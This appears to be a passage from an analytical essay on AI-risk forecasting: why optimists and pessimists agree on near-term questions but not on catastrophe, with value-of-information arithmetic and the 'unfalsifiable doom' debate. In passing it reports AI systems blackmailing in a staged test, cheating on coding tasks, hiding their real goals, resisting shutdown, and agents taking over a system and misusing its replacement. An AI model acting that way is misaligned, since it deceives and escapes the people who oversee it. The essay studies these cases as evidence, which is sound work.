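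This explanation fits the 2021 search well. It also fits the 2025 joint statement, whose signatories expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can. It fits most of the pessimists in the 2023 study less well, because they expected early signs of the behaviour they feared. Their median forecast gave better than even odds that researchers would publish several demonstrations of instrumental convergence by 2030.

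In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI that was nowhere near able to take over visibly misbehaved. This shows that early misbehaviour is possible, and a pessimist who was sure of seeing none would have been wrong. The attack doesn't refute Yudkowsky's account, which concerned an AI that understands when it would be caught.

### How much an optimist can expect to change their mind

Arithmetic limits how far anyone can expect new evidence to move them. Take an optimist who puts catastrophe at 0.1% and let *x* be the probability that, by 2030, their estimate will be 1% or more. If they are consistent, their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, must average 0.1%. The cases at or above 1% contribute at least *x* × 1% to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. Therefore:

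*x* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so *x* ≤ 10%

This limit is among the reasons that Rosenberg and colleagues give for why near-term questions explained so little of the disagreement. The optimist can reach the full 10% only if their estimate would fall to zero in every other case. If it would fall only to 0.05%, the probability is about half as large:

*x* × 1% + (1 − *x*) × 0.05% = 0.1%, so *x* ≈ 5.3%

The same reasoning gives a limit for any starting estimate. For a fall in that estimate, it applies to the person's probability that no catastrophe happens.

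| Estimate now | Estimate later | Highest consistent probability of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% or more | 10% |
| 0.1% | 25% or more | 0.4% |
| 25% | 50% or more | 50% |
| 25% | 1% or less | 76% |

These limits apply to anything a person might learn, including combinations of events. A pessimist can consistently think they will probably be an optimist by 2030, but an optimist can't consistently expect to become a pessimist.

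The arithmetic still allows the two sides' forecasts to differ. A pessimist could give a 60% chance to alarming evidence that the optimist can give at most a 10% chance. The limit should therefore produce some diverging forecasts about such events, as it may have with the evaluators' question.

It also can't fully explain why the 2023 questions were worth so little to optimists. Consider an event with a 10% chance that would raise the optimist's estimate to 1% if it happened and lower it to zero if it didn't. The question's VOI is the expected fall in entropy. As a share of the optimist's maximum, it is:

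(0.00343 − 0.1 × 0.02432) / 0.00343 ≈ 29%

The best question for the median optimist reached 1.15%. Much more informative questions were therefore mathematically possible, but the participants didn't find one that worked for most optimists.

There is also a limit on how far apart two forecasts can be if the forecasters disagree only about catastrophe. Suppose they agree that an event has probability *a* if catastrophe is coming and *b* if it isn't. For a pessimist at 25% and an optimist at 0.1%, the gap is:

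gap between forecasts = 24.9 percentage points × (*a* − *b*)

Even an event that always comes before a catastrophe and never happens otherwise would separate the two sides' forecasts by only 24.9 percentage points. Most events are much weaker signs of catastrophe, so we should expect fairly close forecasts.

On the short version of the evaluators' question, however, the medians were 39 points apart. The pessimists' median was 40%, compared with 25% for catastrophe, so at least 15 points must have come from futures in which AI has dangerous abilities but humanity survives. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous abilities, as well as whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

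### The same event can teach opposite lessons

For each question in the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues counted how many participants would become more or less worried if the event happened. The table gives some of the counts for questions that resolve by 2030.

| Event | Pessimists: more / less / no change | Optimists: more / less / no change |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes and releases better AI software without being asked | 8 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 1 |
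| The American government adopts at least five proposed AI policies | 0 / 11 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 5 |
| AI, acting on its own, swings a democratic election | 5 / 3 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 1 |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 3 / 4 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 2 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 3 |

Nearly all the optimists would treat a rigged election as bad news, but three of the eight pessimists would be reassured. The pessimists already believed AI was dangerous, so some of them would probably be reacting mainly to the danger becoming obvious while there was still time to respond. An optimist would mainly be learning that the danger was real.

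A result that people interpret so differently can't settle their argument. But the difference in interpretation doesn't explain why they make the same forecasts, since two people can give an event the same probability and still disagree about what it would mean. People also agree on how to interpret some results. Almost everyone agreed that AI improving itself unprompted would be a bad sign, and all 11 pessimists agreed that new policies would be a good sign.

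Sometimes people forecast different events without realising it. The reader who withdrew from a bet on household robots had at first pictured a useful machine, but the wording also allowed a useless one. If such differences in interpretation were the main cause of the gap between the two sides' forecasts, the gap should shrink when people study the wording for longer. The gap on government policy changed direction when people spent more time on a similar question. The gap on dangerous abilities remained wide, so it probably reflects a real disagreement.

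### Some forecasts are too wide to miss

Yudkowsky's expectations for the coding model Codex ranged from stagnation to a sudden leap, so no single result could refute them. Critics see this range as a way to avoid being wrong, while Yudkowsky regarded it as an honest statement of what he didn't know.

A wide forecast can still lose over many questions. Suppose Codex's future income could fall into any of ten ranges. One forecaster gives each range 10%. Another gives one range 50% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, at about 5.6% each. If the income falls in the favoured range, the narrower forecaster gains 2.3 bits over the other. If it doesn't, the wider forecaster gains 0.85 bits. If the narrower forecaster is right about the 50%, their average gain is:

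0.5 × 2.32 − 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.74 bits

That is roughly 15 times the evidence the Olympiad bet could be expected to produce. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have compared their uncertainty this way, but they would have had to write down a probability for every range on many questions.

Wide forecasts may also have made the two sides look more alike than they were. People with the same median forecast can disagree sharply about extremes, and the 2022 tournament measured disagreement by comparing medians. In the 2023 study, most questions were about unlikely events, and the pessimists usually gave them higher probabilities, even when the events had little to do with dangerous AI. The pessimists may have been more uncertain about the future in general, or they may have expected more upheaval, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

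### Questions about ability are easier to write

Tests can score an AI's mathematical ability, but there is no agreed way to measure its goals or how well a society is controlling its AI systems. Forecasters therefore ask many questions about ability, on which the two sides have less reason to disagree. Six of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones and all ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet were about ability.

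Sorting the short questions from 2023 by subject gives a rough test of this explanation. Six were about what AI can do: write code, solve mathematics problems, assemble a model car, make forecasts, produce articles and apps, and become suddenly more efficient. Eight were about AI misbehaving or causing harm, including deception, resisting shutdown and large disasters.

| Subject | Questions | Median ratio of pessimists' forecast to optimists' | Median gap |
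|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 6 | 2.9 | 13.5 points |
| Misbehaviour and harm | 8 | 5.8 | 12 points |

Measured by the ratio of their forecasts, the two sides disagreed roughly twice as much on questions about misbehaviour and harm as on the other questions, so a yes on a question about misbehaviour or harm would provide more evidence. Measured in percentage points, they disagreed roughly equally on both groups. Some questions could go in either group, but the comparison suggests that the subject matters less than people often assume.

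The conditional trees support the same caution. Several of those questions were about losing control to AI, but optimists' and pessimists' forecasts seldom differed by much more than a factor of two. In 2023, on questions about society's response, the two sides agreed closely about public opinion but had wide, unstable gaps on policy.

### Different starting assumptions

In the 2023 study, a recorded call between Wesley, a pessimist, and Blake, an optimist, showed how people could agree about the near term and still be far apart on extinction. Wesley compared humanity to the driver of an accelerating car with no working brakes. Wesley expected a crash but couldn't say exactly how the driver would die. Someone who forecast only from experience would point out that the driver had been steering safely for a long time.

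Blake partly accepted the comparison and would not have been surprised by a crash. But forecasting extinction by 2100 also means predicting when the crash will happen, and a century is a very short part of human history. Blake found it suspicious that the dangerous period happened to match the lifetimes of people now alive.

They then found they expected much the same from safety research. Blake said existing safeguards did not look sufficient and wasn't sure anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley agreed with both points but couldn't see how they led to an estimate of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a vast number of outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those should leave humanity alive, and concluded that most of their disagreements were "not resolvable by forecasts".

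A starting assumption shaped Wesley's view, but Wesley named two developments that could change it. One was a reliable way to supervise AI whose work people can't check. The other was a solution to AI that behaves well only because it is hiding its real goals. If researchers solved both problems, nearly all of Wesley's fear would go away. Otherwise, Wesley thought humanity's chances were about even.

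*Why They Disagree* compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The disagreements were mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and seldom about values.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun argues that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Most of their disagreement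 concerns AI that nobody has built, so they could make identical forecasts for 2028.

The idea that pessimists trust theory while optimists trust evidence has less support. *Why They Disagree* compared arguments on the same topic and found that both sides used a similar mix of premise types. Across all topics, arguments for pessimistic conclusions were slightly longer, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimistic ones. The analysis covers only what podcast guests said aloud, with language models filling in the premises they left unstated. The participants in the 2023 study may have differed more.

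Different starting assumptions can explain how people agree about 2030 and disagree about 2100. But this explanation doesn't predict which near-term questions will divide people, so it is hard to test against the cases.

### The charge that pessimism is unfalsifiable

Critics have long complained that pessimists predict the end of the world but nothing unusual before it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien goals and eventually kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the dispute because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

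Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training didn't include, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a staged test, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human failings, which fit a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives.

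Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence because companies keep training their models until the models sound friendly. The essay compares this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Both generosity and a murder plot would explain the cookies, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

The cookie comparison isn't decisive, because it assumes the low prior odds of danger that pessimists dispute. People know from long experience that almost no colleagues are poisoners, but nobody has experience with AI that could overpower humanity. If a safe AI and a dangerous one are equally likely to act friendly, friendliness has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves the prior odds unchanged. It doesn't support high prior odds either, so Yudkowsky and Soares still need an independent argument for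 theirs.

The essay also accuses them of explaining evidence only after it appears. This isn't entirely fair in the case of friendly AI. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky described operators who would be pleased by an AI that avoided whatever they disapproved of. He hadn't predicted how easily companies would make chatbots agreeable, but he had said in advance that good behaviour wouldn't reassure him. His theory is therefore less of an after-the-fact explanation than the essay suggests, though this doesn't make it easier to test.

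In a direct reply to the essay, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. suggests that AI systems may not attempt a takeover unless they know they could succeed. This implies a prediction that misbehaviour should become more common as systems grow more capable and better informed about their situation. A pessimist who accepts this argument should become less worried if that doesn't happen.

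A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for empirical evidence alone because it rules out theoretical arguments before anyone has considered them. The objection is reasonable where there is no precedent to study. It does less to defend near-certainty of doom, because we might expect a theory strong enough to justify that certainty to predict some earlier events too.

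Some defenders of the pessimists say that the pessimists did make successful predictions, because they expected general, agent-like AI within decades when many people thought it was centuries away or impossible. Those predictions distinguish them from people who doubted the technology, but not from optimists who expected the same technology and a good outcome. The defenders add that if two views have predicted the same events so far, neither is easier to test against the other. This is correct, so the success of those predictions can't decide between the two views.

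The most testable disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods developed on weak AI must work the first time on AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between these two kinds of AI. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and correct faults. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic says it has removed blackmail from its newer models, but when OpenAI replaced a system that its agents had taken over, the agents were misusing the replacement within a day or so. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the methods would still work on much stronger AI, so even a perfect record of repairs wouldn't satisfy them.

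If a serious incident would raise pessimists' estimated probability of catastrophe, then by the same arithmetic a period without one must lower it at least a little, so they can't treat both misbehaviour and good behaviour as signs of doom. In 2023, most pessimists accepted this for the evaluators' question and would have worried slightly less if the evaluators had found nothing.

### What would alarm an optimist

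Barnett and colleagues, who are optimists, imply that they would change their minds if AI systems were caught plotting to kill people, but they don't name any lesser event that would make them more worried.

The optimists in the 2023 study did name some events that would change their forecasts. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median optimist would go from 0.1% to 1%, a change of about 3.3 bits. A solution to alignment would take the median pessimist from 25% to 2%, or about four bits the other way. The two sides would therefore respond almost equally strongly, but optimists gave the discovery of dangerous abilities only a 1% chance, and pessimists gave a solution to alignment 5%.

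An optimist who moves to 1% may still seem complacent to a pessimist, but that is because the optimist started from a low estimate. The stronger complaint is that so few events would move optimists. Of the study's 36 questions that resolved by 2030, 23 met a very low standard of importance for the median pessimist, 0.1% of the maximum VOI, but only four did for the median optimist. This standard already allows for the optimists' low estimates because it is relative to each person's own maximum. By this measure, pessimism was the more testable view, contrary to the usual accusation. These figures describe how 22 people expected to react, and they might react differently to a real event.

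### Disagreement is common and shared cruxes are rare

Agreement may not be what needs explaining. The two sides' medians differed by more than ten percentage points on half of the 36 questions in the 2023 study. Participants had suggested or discussed most of these questions because they seemed relevant to catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament the two sides broadly agreed, but on questions that the organisers had written, many of them unrelated to AI.

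Of the 18 questions with wide gaps, only two mattered to the median person on both sides, even by the 0.1% standard: the longer question about evaluators and the question about superforecasters, on which the optimists were partly predicting themselves. None of the 18 questions without wide gaps mattered to both. In the one study that measured both forecasts and their importance, the two sides often disagreed widely, but rarely on questions that mattered to both. The conditional trees are a partial exception, since interviews about extinction produced several questions that mattered to optimists but drew fairly similar forecasts from the two sides.

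Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that any single question could remove most of a large disagreement, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. They give a hypothetical example of such a question. Alice gives catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think it is 90% likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. But they disagree about how likely that growth is, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%. By the study's measure, learning whether the growth occurs would remove over 99% of their disagreement about catastrophe.

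Alice and Bob can resolve their dispute by 2030 because it is almost entirely about whether an event will happen by then. The closest real case was the question of whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities, on which the two sides' forecasts were also far apart. But Alice and Bob would agree on the probability of catastrophe once they knew the answer, whereas the real optimists and pessimists would still disagree. If the evaluators found the abilities, the median optimist would put the probability at 1% and the median pessimist at 25%.
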